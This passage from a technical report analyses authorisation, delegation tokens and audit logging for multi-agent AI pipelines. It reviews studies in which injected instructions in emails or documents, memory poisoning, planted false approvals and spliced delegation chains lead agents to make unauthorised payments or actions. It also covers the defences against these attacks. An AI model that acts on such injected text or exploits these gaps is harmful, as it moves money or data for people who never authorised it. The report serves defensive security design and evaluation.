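The first of these stops case B, because the supplier's email leads through O and P to a payment. Case C passes because it involves no outside text. Case A also passes, because O and P are the company's own trusted agents and SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases but not users. Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" for an untrusted agent that steers a trusted one, so their policy doesn't cover Ana's request. A company could add a label for users, but that would duplicate the check that intersection already makes on Ana's permissions.

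Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 74 tools for banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Injected instructions succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. None succeeded against SEAgent. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, instructions planted in a document database succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the undefended agent, depending on the kind of harm, and never against SEAgent.

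Tests on a third benchmark, API-Bank, measured how much useful function was lost with SEAgent. It raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, but did on 5.13% of those that needed three or more. The share of correct tool calls rose slightly for one-tool tasks but fell from 79.27% to 71.34% for two-tool tasks. In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory component, that share fell from 74.39% to 50.00% for two-tool tasks and from 72.97% to 68.29% overall.

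The 5.13% comes from only two tasks, in which an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these false alarms. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker's edit could then reach the same sensitive tools. Ben has the same problem if he wants to pay an invoice that arrived by email. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking, though a user who chooses "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception.

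These results show that the policies stop the attacks Ji and colleagues wrote them for. How much legitimate multi-agent work the policies would block is still unknown. Ji and colleagues ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, but they switched the policies off because a language model was simulating the tools. They also measured attack success and false alarms on different benchmarks, and their evidence on untrusted agents is one worked example, the smart lock.

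### How far narrow static roles go

A static role check needs much less information than any of these alternatives. It works without carrying Ana's name across two handovers, keeping a reliable record of the task or tracing where a piece of text came from. Its decisions are also easy to audit, and an email cannot change a role's permissions. If P may pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $5,000 without a second person's approval, an attacker gains far less through either the caller route or the content route.

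Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, provide some of the best evidence for narrow static permissions. They built a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves or rejects each task, and an executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. They gave it 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks and repeated the main tests three times.

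In one attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a routine that approved everything replaced the validator. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. With a signed token required for the task and a separate policy check before each action, the executor carried out no unsafe task, even though the validator still approved everything. The added checks blocked no safe task.

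In a follow-up test, run once, Safin and colleagues tried each control separately. Against an attacker who had the signing key, the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none. The first version of the policy had copied the correct answers from the test set, so they wrote another by hand. This second version, a fixed list of which actions may touch which resources, worked equally well. The list is very close to a narrow static role. It uses only the proposed action and its resources, not the user, the task or the history.

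In their other attack, Safin and colleagues planted a false approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. No unsafe action followed, even without the added controls, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the validator also rejected 59.3% of safe tasks without the added controls and 49.1% with them. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the validator's judgement. Removing such claims before the validator read the text cut wrongful rejections to 7.4%. Most of the lost function in this study therefore came from the validator model's wrongful rejections, and very little came from the fixed rules.

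The fixed list worked because the unsafe tasks in the test differed from the safe ones in their action or resource. Cases A and B do not differ from C in that way. The study is therefore evidence that static roles can stop agents from acting outside their jobs, but not that static roles can stop an agent from doing its normal job for the wrong person.

Many systems do not yet restrict agents' tools by role. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, by default gives a sub-agent every tool except four that manage sessions, so even a sub-agent created for a small task can run shell commands. They propose a registry that sets each sub-agent's tools by role when the sub-agent starts, allows no later changes, and prevents a parent from granting anything it lacks.

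Roles can even stop case A if the company separates its agents by user group. If clerks and treasurers have different orchestrators and only the treasurers' orchestrator may call P, P can reject a call from the clerks' orchestrator based on that orchestrator's identity, without any record of Ana. The company then has to run more agents and make sure that the clerks' orchestrator cannot reach P through another agent.

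This may be enough for routine work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts standing permissions for tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. A $48,200 payment is neither, so the company also needs to check its originating user and task.

With one shared orchestrator, any role broad enough to allow case C also allows A and B. Static role checks also miss a total that builds up over several permitted payments, and a change in Ben's permissions while P's stay the same. None of these situations produces a denial, so an alert on denied requests would not fire.

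### A test for an existing policy

*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses pairs of scenarios in which the request stays the same and only the caller or the author of a document changes. The same method can test an access policy. The test runs on a copy of the system in which the payment tool records calls without moving money. The tester submits the agent's tool call by hand, with the user and source information that would normally accompany it, because a model that refused to make the call would hide a gap in the policy.

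1. **Change the user.** Send one privileged request for a user who may take the action, then for one who may not. If the policy allows both, it misses the caller route.
2. **Change the author.** For the permitted user, submit an action that a document requested. Keep the document identical, but attribute it first to a colleague with authority over the task and then to an outsider. If the policy allows both, it misses the content route. If it blocks both, it will probably also block legitimate work that starts from a document.
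3. **Change the payee.** Keep the user and task the same and substitute another account number. If the policy allows this, it does not check the values that matter.
4. **Try the service's own work.** Trigger something the service must do but its users may not, such as the fraud-list lookup. A denial means the policy applies the users' limits too widely.
5. **Remove a permission during a job.** Start a long task, withdraw the user's permission, and let the task continue. If the privileged action still succeeds, the policy is relying on an old check.

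The first two can be done on paper by listing the policy's inputs. If the originating user is not among them, and nothing else in the request differs between users, the policy must return the same decision for both. The same applies to the document's author.

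## What an API gateway can verify about earlier agents

An access policy can use the originating user as an input only if the request carries reliable information about that user. In the invented company, requests to the payment system first reach an API gateway, and what the gateway can enforce depends on the credential P presents.

### One request through the gateway

In case A, P asks the gateway to release $48,200 and presents an access token. Suppose the token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format in which an authorisation server signs a set of named fields called claims. A typical gateway handles the request in eight steps.

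| Step | What the gateway does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Checks the token against the issuer's public key | The issuer made this token and nobody has altered it |
| Issuer | Looks for the issuer on a list | The company trusts that authorisation server |
| Expiry | Compares the expiry time with the clock | The token is still valid, though the permission behind it may have changed |
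| Audience | Reads which service the token is for | The issuer meant it for the payment system |
| Scope | Looks for the right to release payments | The issuer allowed this kind of action |
| Route rule | Applies the policy for this command | P's role covers payments up to $50,000 |
| Rate limit | Counts P's recent calls | P is within its quota |
| Forwarding | Sends the request to the payment system | Nothing further |

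Ana's request passes every step, and everything in the last column is true of it. But no step establishes who started the job, whether that person is allowed to release payments, or what text led P to make the call.

With a bearer token, the gateway cannot even verify that P is the caller, because a thief could present the same token. Two standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, fix this by making the caller prove that it holds a private key tied to the token. They help against stolen tokens but not in cases A and B, where the real P is calling.

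Some gateways also lose information when they forward a request, because they replace the caller's token with their own credential. The payment system's log then shows the gateway as the caller, and P appears only in the gateway's log.

### Four ways for an agent to identify itself

The gateway's checks stay much the same whichever credential arrives, but the credential determines whose permissions they test.

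| Credential | What the gateway can verify in case A | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The caller has the key | Allow |
| P's own service credential | The caller is P | Allow |
| Ana's token, passed along | The token belongs to Ana | Deny, because Ana may not pay |
| Exchanged token naming Ana and P | P is calling on Ana's behalf | Deny, if the issuer or the gateway checks Ana's permissions |

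A shared API key is a fixed secret that several programs use. If O, M and P share one, the gateway cannot distinguish P's payment request from one that M sent after reading a hostile email. *Who's Driving?*, Inckot's slide deck for the security vendor Runlayer, reports that 53% of tool servers still use static keys, but gives no source.

In the running example so far, P has used its own service credential. Developers sometimes try to improve on this by having the agent add the user's name in an ordinary request header. The gateway can read this header but cannot verify it, because an agent wrote it. An agent that had followed hostile instructions could write Ben's name instead of Ana's.

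Passing Ana's own token down the chain stops case A but creates other problems. Ana's token was meant for O, so the gateway must either skip the audience check or reject every passed-along token, including Ben's in case C. Each agent along the way could also use the token for anything Ana may do. In case B, an agent that has just read a stranger's instructions would hold the treasurer's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that the receiving system's logs may show a different identity from that of the server that forwarded the token.

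An exchanged token avoids these problems, at the price of an extra call to the authorisation server at each handover.

### A token that names both Ana and P

Under RFC 8693, the company would build the token for case A as follows:

1. Ana signs in, and O receives a token with Ana as its subject.
2. O sends that token and its own credential to the authorisation server and asks for a token addressed to P. The new token has Ana as subject and O as actor.
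3. P sends the token it received from O, with its own credential, and asks for one addressed to the payment system.
4. P presents the result to the gateway.

Decoded, the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "nbf": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "scope": "payments:release",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-P",
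    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-O"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four claims give the issuer, the audience and the five-minute period in which the token is valid. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Ana. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, P, and the inner one identifies the earlier actor, O.

Under section 4.1 of the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", so access decisions may use only the top-level claims and the current actor. The gateway may refuse the payment because of Ana, who is named in a top-level claim, or because of P, the current actor, but not because the request came through O, an earlier actor. A company that gives clerks and treasurers separate orchestrators therefore has to enforce that separation at P, where the orchestrator is still the current actor.

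The likely reason for this rule is that the authorisation server has a chance to judge every handover as it happens. It receives both tokens, can authenticate the agent making the request, and can refuse. Jones and colleagues also define a claim for this purpose, `may_act`, which names a party that may act for the subject. If Ana's first token contains

```
"may_act": { "sub": "agent-O" }
```

then the server can refuse an exchange by any agent other than O. On this view, the gateway can rely on the issuer and has no need to reconstruct the chain. But `may_act` is optional, and so is client authentication. Without client authentication, anyone who has stolen a token can trade it for others.

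Token exchange also doesn't stop case A by itself. The standard leaves the issuer's policy to each company. If the authorisation server limits the new token to what Ana may do, it will refuse P the `payments:release` scope, and the request will never reach the gateway. If it sets the scope from P's role, it will issue the token shown above, in which a clerk appears as the subject of a payment right. The gateway then needs its own rule:

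```
allow   if aud is the payment system
        and scope includes payments:release
        and act.sub is agent-P
        and sub may release payments
```

This rule blocks case A, but only if the gateway applies it to every payment. If the gateway still accepts P's plain service credential, Ana's request will go through whenever P uses that credential instead. Cases B and C both pass, because each produces a token with Ben as subject, P as current actor and O as prior actor. In case B, an email prompted the payment, but the token has no claim that records the email.

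An exchange request that lists several services and several scopes covers every scope at every service, so an agent can request more access than it intended. If O lists the invoice store and the payment system with the scopes "read" and "release", it requests the right to release payments even if it only wanted to read from the payment system. The subject can be a pseudonym to protect the person's privacy, but the gateway then needs a way to look up that person's permissions.

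An exchange also happens only once and leaves no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Ben's original token may not cancel tokens that agents have already obtained with it. Short token lifetimes therefore matter. Inckot describes a different approach at Runlayer, whose gateway stores a record of each delegation and checks it again on every request, so withdrawing a delegation takes effect at the next call. The gateway also applies the intersection rule to the agent and the user.

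### False delegation histories

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes a weakness in this design. It was reported in February 2026 to the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains these standards. An attacker who controls an agent in delegation chains can have it request an exchange using a user's token from one job and another agent's credential from an unrelated job. The authorisation server verifies that each is genuine, but the standard does not require it to verify that they belong together. The server may therefore issue a properly signed token recording a handover that never took place.

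Suppose the invented company also has a refund agent, R, that works only for Ben. An attacker who took over O and obtained R's credential could get a token that lists R as acting for Ana. The token's signature would pass the gateway's check, and an investigator might spend a day examining R, which had nothing to do with the request.

Recipients are not allowed to use earlier actors in access decisions, but according to the write-up, a false history can still do harm because companies rely on it for audits, compliance reports and the detection of unusual behaviour. The weakness can also affect access decisions. In the write-up's example, the false link is between the user and the *current* actor, and the standard requires recipients to consider both.

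The case has other weaknesses. It rests on a reading of the standard and three imagined scenarios, with no attack on a working product. The precedent it cites, CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID identity service, was a different mistake, in which a service failed to check which customer an actor token came from. The write-up also counts cases in which the second agent willingly supplies its credential. In those cases the first agent has passed on the user's authority, so the recorded handover arguably did happen, though nobody approved it.

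A company can reduce the risk without waiting for a new standard. Its authorisation server can enforce `may_act` and refuse a request from any agent other than the one named in the actor credential. It can also require that the user's token was addressed to the agent now requesting to act. These checks don't fully protect against an approved agent that an attacker has taken over. Listing permitted actors in advance is also awkward, because an orchestrator often learns which agent it needs only during a job.

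The write-up also recommends keeping a separate record of every handover on the server and comparing tokens with it. For an investigator, the nested actors in a token are therefore a lead to confirm against the issuer's record of exchanges.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to have each agent sign its own part of the history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six variants, combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" variants, recipients trust the authorisation server's account of the chain. In the "verified" variants, each agent also signs a proof of its step, and the server adds the proof to a running cryptographic value that depends on all earlier steps. An attacker who copied R's credential but not its signing key should then be unable to add R to a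 chain.

Either kind of token can disclose the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. A gateway cannot apply a rule about earlier agents if the token does not disclose them. Prasad and colleagues give a bank's wire-payment pipeline as an example of the most private option. They leave the safety of the request's content out of scope. In case B, even a fully verified chain would correctly show that Ben's authority passed through O to P. An earlier IETF draft proposed replacing the "informational only" history, whereas the newer one keeps the standard's meaning and adds rules that companies can choose to use.

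*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the problem that systems identify agents inconsistently. Many infer the agent from `client_id`, the identifier of the registered application, which fails when several agents share one registration. The profile keeps the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, requires a second field that makes the agent's name unique, and recommends another that states the type of actor, such as an AI agent. If the type is missing, a gateway whose rules depend on it has to treat the actor as unclassified.

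For sensitive actions, McGuinness recommends basing the decision on the user and the current actor together, as the gateway rule above does. The profile does not specify which agents may act for which users. It also warns that an issuer does not authenticate earlier actors by copying them into a new token. A companion draft, IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), would add signed receipts so recipients can check those earlier steps.

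Transaction tokens are used inside a company, where one request may pass through many services. A dedicated service issues a token that carries the user's identity and the request's context from one internal call to the next. In McGuinness's example, Alice authorises an agent to book a trip. She remains the subject when the request enters the travel company's domain and when that company issues a transaction token for its booking tool, and only the current actor changes. In the invented company, such a token could keep Ana identified as the user in calls between O, P and the payment system, even if some of those calls bypassed the gateway.

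Several other drafts address related problems. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate claim for the chain because `act` records only identities. WorkOS, an identity vendor, describes a draft under which the consent screen would show the agent's name and the token would name the user, the application and the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to apply existing standards and defines no new protocol. The draft furthest along is a working-group document on carrying identity between organisations. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, put it out for final comments in spring 2026.

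| Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining across domains | Adopted by the working group; final comments closed on 11 May 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft of 15 June, expiring on 17 December 2026 |
| Actor profile | Individual draft; version 00 ran until 1 November 2026 |
| Actor receipts | Companion draft of April 2026 |
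| Delegation chain claim | Individual draft of 6 June, expiring on 8 December 2026 |
| Agent named on the consent screen | Revision of August 2025; not adopted |
| Guidance on existing standards | Individual draft, expiring on 7 January 2027 |

Anyone may submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. The working group met several times in September 2026, with more meetings planned for October, to discuss whether OAuth's assumptions still hold for software that acts with little human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussion there does not mean acceptance. A vendor that advertises "standard" verification of multi-agent chains should therefore be able to name the draft and version it implements. RFC 8693 itself is a published standard.

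### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software runs an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server that provides access to the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, makes authorisation optional. Servers that communicate over the web and support authorisation should follow its rules, while those running as local processes take their credentials from the machine they run on.

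Under the Model Context Protocol, a client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

This rules out the third credential compared earlier, the user's forwarded token, but does not specify a replacement. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that developers have to work out for themselves how a server should act on a user's behalf. Explicit support for token exchange is an open request, number 214, on the protocol's repository. If P were an MCP server, it could correctly reject every misdirected token, obtain its own token for the payment system, and pay Ana's supplier. The company would have followed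 the specification, but its gateway would still have information only about P.

The specification also lets an agent's authority grow during a job, which is the reverse of attenuation. When a token lacks a required scope, the server names the missing scope in its refusal, and a client acting for a user should normally try to obtain it. The client requests the new scope together with the ones it requested before, to keep access it still needs. If hostile text sends an agent to a more powerful tool, the refusal can therefore lead the client to request more authority, and the outcome depends on whether the authorisation server or the user turns the request down. A scope that widens soon after an agent has read outside text is worth recording.

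The July revision puts the MCP method and tool name in request headers, according to *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article by the access-control vendor Permit.io. A gateway can therefore apply a different rule to each tool without reading the request body, but it still has to read the body to check a payee or an amount.

The revision's six other authorisation changes include confirming which server issued a response and keeping credentials tied to their issuer. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) says the changes clarify established practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. An optional extension that became stable in June lets companies manage access to MCP servers centrally, through their staff sign-in system. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) presents it mainly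 as a way to spare users repeated consent prompts.

Deployed servers may fall well short of the current MCP specification. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. A reviewer should therefore test what a server accepts, starting with whether it accepts a valid token issued for a different service.

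### One client identity for many agents

A gateway can also create a confused deputy problem. Suppose a company puts an MCP gateway between its agents and an outside mail service. The mail service treats every request from the gateway as coming from the same registered application, whichever agent is behind it. When Ana first approves access, the mail service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

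An attacker can now register their own client with the gateway and send Ana a link that starts a new authorisation. The mail service recognises the gateway's identity, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The gateway then delivers the authorisation code to the attacker's client, which can use it to act as Ana even though she approved a different agent. Inckot describes the same problem between agents, where agent B inherits agent A's consent.

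The attack needs four conditions:

- The gateway uses one fixed identity with the outside service.
- New clients can register themselves with the gateway.
- The outside service remembers consent in a cookie.
- The gateway does not obtain consent for each client separately.

The required fix removes the last condition. Before it contacts the outside service, the gateway must check whether this user has approved this particular client. If not, it must show its own consent page that lists the client's name, the access requested and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the one the client registered.

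The July revision deprecates self-registration, the second condition, but keeps it for compatibility with older systems. Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still applies to some gateways. The mail service's log doesn't help an investigator much because it shows the gateway acting for Ana both times, so the gateway has to record which client made each request.

### A test of a stricter gateway

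Dantuluri and Sundi designed a control that combines many of these repairs and published a study of it on 31 August 2026. They assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes. A system meets their standard only if such an agent still cannot exceed the authority it was given, cannot use a stolen credential from elsewhere, and leaves a record that investigators can trace.

They derived eight requirements from this standard and applied them to three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and to the MCP authorisation specification. For LangGraph they ran a scripted agent and watched whether its forbidden tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. None of them claims to be an authorisation system, so developers have to add one. MCP did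 somewhat better:

| Requirement | Dantuluri and Sundi's score for MCP |
|---|---|
| Trace all authority back to a person | Partial |
| Narrow authority at every handover | Absent |
| Tie credentials to their holder | Partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Met |
| Rotate keys automatically | Partial in one table, absent in another |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | Partial in one table, absent in another |
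| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | Absent in one table, partial in another |
| Decide outside the model | Partial |

The inconsistent scores show how much these ratings depend on judgement. The one full mark is also generous, because the specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools, much like a gateway. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires soon, and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against that token without consulting a model. The program is about 160 lines of Python.

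They compared the broker with a default system they wrote themselves, in which agents share one powerful bearer token and the model decides what to allow. They tested four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. All four succeeded against the default system, and the broker blocked all four. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the default system had none of the eight protections and was almost certain to fail.

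The broker also blocked 11 attacks aimed at its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using a token derived from a revoked one. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, which is good evidence that its signature check works, though any sound signature scheme should do the same. This test is not relevant to cases A and B, in which every token is genuine. One further attack succeeded, as the researchers had expected. An attacker who could present another agent's identity along with its token could use the token. The broker's reliability therefore depends on the system that identifies the calling agent.

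In a simulation of 2,000 random delegations, the broker cut a compromised sub-agent's reach from 8,100 actions to an average of 1.5. The sub-agent could reach exactly the subtask it had been given, so the average reflects the size of the simulated tasks and would have been higher with larger ones. The researchers also stress the more general result that, with the broker, an attacker's reach depends on the task and no longer grows with the company's systems.

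Speed should not be an obstacle, since a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4 microseconds on a laptop, far less than a language model takes to respond. These figures exclude network delays and the work of running an identity system.

VotalAI, which employs the researchers and sells such controls, has not released the broker's code. The researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. An independent test with real tasks would be more informative, because someone would have to write the grants that the simulation supplied automatically.

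Even a perfect broker can't stop an agent from misusing the authority its task requires. If Ben's grant covers payments to any supplier, the broker will allow a payment that a tampered email has redirected to the wrong supplier.

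## What security logs record, and what is needed to rebuild a chain

When the gateway lets an escalation through, the company needs records from which someone can work out afterwards who started the job. In case A, with P using its own service credential, the company's systems might write these five entries. (The identity provider signs people in and, here, also issues tokens to agents.)

```
identity provider  09:41:17  sign-in  user=ana  session=s-771
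orchestrator       10:00:01  task     user=ana  session=s-771
                             request="pay supplier S-40 $48,200"  sent_to=agent-P
identity provider  10:00:02  token    client=agent-P  token_id=t-58c
                             scope=payments:release
gateway            10:00:03  request  client=agent-P  token_id=t-58c
                             request_id=g-9102  result=forwarded
payment system     10:00:04  payment  actor=agent-P  role=payments-operator
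                             request_id=g-9102  amount=48200  result=allowed
```

All five entries are accurate, and a person reading them in this order can see what happened. A SIEM has to join them by shared values, which leaves them in two separate groups. The session number connects Ana's sign-in to her request, and the token and request numbers connect P's token to the payment. The second and third entries are linked only by the time and the name `agent-P`, which appears in every job P does. If Ana and Ben both sent P a request within the same two seconds, the SIEM would have two candidate requests for each payment.

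The other joins can fail too. If P reuses one token for several payments before it expires, the token number matches all of them. The request number helps only if the gateway passes it on and the payment system logs it.

P's own log is probably the easiest place to link O's message to the payment, because P handles both. P's ordinary code could write O's session number and the gateway's request number in one entry. The code would have to track which outgoing call belongs to which incoming request, and an investigator would have to trust P's log.

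Logs often show a call that an agent made for a user exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. If cases B and C used a credential with this problem instead, the payment log would show Ben and no agent. A token that names both the user and the current actor lets the gateway log both.

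### How many organisations can trace an agent's action

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. A company that could trace the $48,200 only to P could truthfully answer yes, so the share that can trace an action to a person is probably lower. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

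A later survey by the same organisation, commissioned by the identity vendor Aembit, suggests some reasons. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% had agents that sometimes ran under a person's identity. It also reports that 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, though some of that 68% may be able to distinguish them fairly well.

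### What the main cloud audit logs keep

If the company ran its agents on one of the large cloud platforms, the platform's audit log would have fields for delegated calls, but those fields would cover less of case A than a reader would expect from their names.

The first field to look for is the one that identifies the original user. In CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), this is `sourceIdentity`. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes it as the identity of the original user behind a request, and it stays in the log even when that user takes on one role and then uses it to take on another. An administrator has to configure it first. The value is also passed along with credentials, and in case A, P receives a message from O but none of Ana's credentials. P takes on its role under its own identity, so the field would be empty or would contain whatever P supplied.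 The `onBehalfOf` field also gives a user's ID, but only for people who sign in through AWS's own staff sign-in service.

Google Cloud's `serviceDelegationHistory` field matches case A almost exactly. Google Cloud's *AuditLog* explains it with the example "service A uses its own account to do something for user B", and the field includes the original user. But it covers delegation across Google's own services, and Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* says that only some of Google's service agents fill it in. A payment agent that the company built itself would not get this history automatically.

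Google's logs also give the most detail about the agents in between. When one identity impersonates a service account, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` lists the identities behind the call in their original order. If O had obtained P's credentials by impersonation, the entry would show P as the caller and O as the identity behind it. CloudTrail shows the current role and, if configured, the original user, but doesn't list the steps between them. Its `invokedByDelegate` field identifies an outside product provider's account, not handovers between a company's agents.

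Microsoft has done the most to mark which identities are agents. In the logs of Entra, its identity service, a property called `agentType` distinguishes ordinary users and applications from agents, the templates used to create agents, and user accounts that belong to agents. An audit entry can show both who initiated an operation and who performed it. Google's format has a `callerAgent` field for the same purpose, but the documentation does not yet specify its contents. On AWS, an agent built with Bedrock AgentCore has an execution role for reaching AWS services and a separate workload identity for tokens it obtains on behalf of users. The CloudTrail entry for a call to an AWS service would normally show the role, so an investigator has to find the user through the workload identity.

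| Log | Original user | Agents in between | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | `sourceIdentity` or `onBehalfOf` | Current role only | Depends on configuration and on how the user signed in |
| Google Cloud audit logs | `originalPrincipal`, inside `serviceDelegationHistory` | Ordered list | The first covers some Google services, the second only impersonation |
| Microsoft Entra | `initiatedBy`, if a person initiated the operation | `performedBy`, with `agentType` | Covers identity operations and sign-ins, so a payment would not appear |

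Some useful entries are not logged by default. Google Cloud logs the creation of short-lived credentials only after an administrator turns on Data Access logs. An administrator must also turn on these logs for calls to Google's MCP servers, using a separate setting, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. In Entra, an agent's sign-in may appear in any of four sign-in logs, so searching only one can miss it. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules do not recognise the new `agentType` values.

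A few fields help join logs. According to AWS, when a user signs in through its access portal, `credentialId` holds the portal session's ID, which ties the user's later actions to that sign-in. Google's logs include the name of the software that made a call, but the caller supplies the name and nobody authenticates it, so it is weak evidence of which agent was running.

### Common formats for logs and traces

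Each of these logs has its own field names. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events a common set of field names, so that one search can cover several products. OpenTelemetry is a standard for tracing, which follows a request through a system. It records each operation as a span linked to the span that caused it, and the connected spans form a trace. It can also carry extra values, called baggage, from one service to the next.

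Neither OCSF nor OpenTelemetry defines delegation, according to Mishra and Sharad. OCSF treats it as an optional annotation. OpenTelemetry could carry a delegation identifier in its baggage, but it has no rules for who may create one, how one delegation relates to another, or what a missing identifier means. A company can put the right value into either format but has to write those rules itself.

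### Two explanations for the same log

In June 2026 Mishra and Sharad proved that better searching can't make up for the missing value. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, which may cover many separate runs. Their proof uses five things:

```
E          the recorded events
R_causal   which event led to which
attr       each event's actor, action, resource, outcome and time
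D          the delegations
R_auth     which events happened under which delegation
```

Ordinary logs and traces hold the first three, but the investigator wants the last. The proof starts with any log of at least two events and assumes there were two delegations, d1 and d2. It assigns some events to d1 and the rest to d2, then divides them differently. The log is identical in both cases because nothing in it depends on the assignment, so no search of the log can show which assignment is true. With six events and two delegations, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments.

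Their example has six events by one agent working under two delegations at the same time. The last column of this table was added for this report, for a reason explained below.

| Event | Trace | Grouped by trace | Grouped by tool | A third grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read file r1 in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
| 2. Read r2 in Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d1 |
| 3. Read file r3 in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d2 |
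| 4. Read r4 in Confluence | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 5. Post r5 to Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 6. Write file r6 in Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |

Mishra and Sharad present the groupings by trace and by tool as two incompatible readings of the log, but they are the same because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else. This slip in the example does not affect the proof, since the third grouping fits the log equally well and differs from the other two.

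Suppose r3 is a list of salaries. If grouping the events by trace is correct, the job that posted to Slack had read only Slack and Confluence. If the third grouping is correct, that job read the salary list and then posted to Slack, which may be a leak. An investigator with only these six entries cannot tell which grouping is correct.

The result follows almost directly from its main assumption, that nothing recorded about an event reveals its delegation. Real logs often contain hints about the delegation. If Ana and Ben had each started one job and every entry included the user's name, an investigator could easily separate the jobs. The assumption fits best when one agent works on several jobs at once under its own name, as P does.

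### Why session and trace numbers are not enough

In case A, a trace number would connect Ana's request to the payment and join the two groups of log entries into one if O, P and the payment system all passed it on. A company that already has tracing should use it this way.

But a trace links actions by cause and effect, and these links can differ from the chain of authority. When P looks up a payee in the fraud list while handling Ben's payment, the lookup belongs to the same trace but uses P's own authority. If the bank's system is down and P retries the payment the next morning, the retry may start a new trace even though it still relies on Ben's original grant.

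Session and task numbers have similar problems, as Mishra and Sharad explain. Agents that run in different software each start their own session, and a retry can open another. The number can also show only that two events share a session, not that O's job led to P's. An investigator needs that link to find everything that followed from Ana's request.

### Recording the delegation when it happens

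Since nobody can reliably recover the delegation afterwards, Mishra and Sharad propose recording it at the time. Their gateway sits between agents and the tools they call. It may be a separate server, a small program running beside each agent, or a library inside the agent's software. In case A it would work like this:

1. Ana gives O a task. The gateway authenticates her, creates the identifier `del-1`, and records Ana as the user and O as the agent.
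2. O asks P for the payment. The gateway creates `del-2` for this handover and records `del-1` as its parent.
3. P calls the payment system. The gateway attaches `del-2` to the event and forwards the call.
4. An investigator who starts from the payment finds `del-2`, follows it to `del-1`, and reaches Ana.

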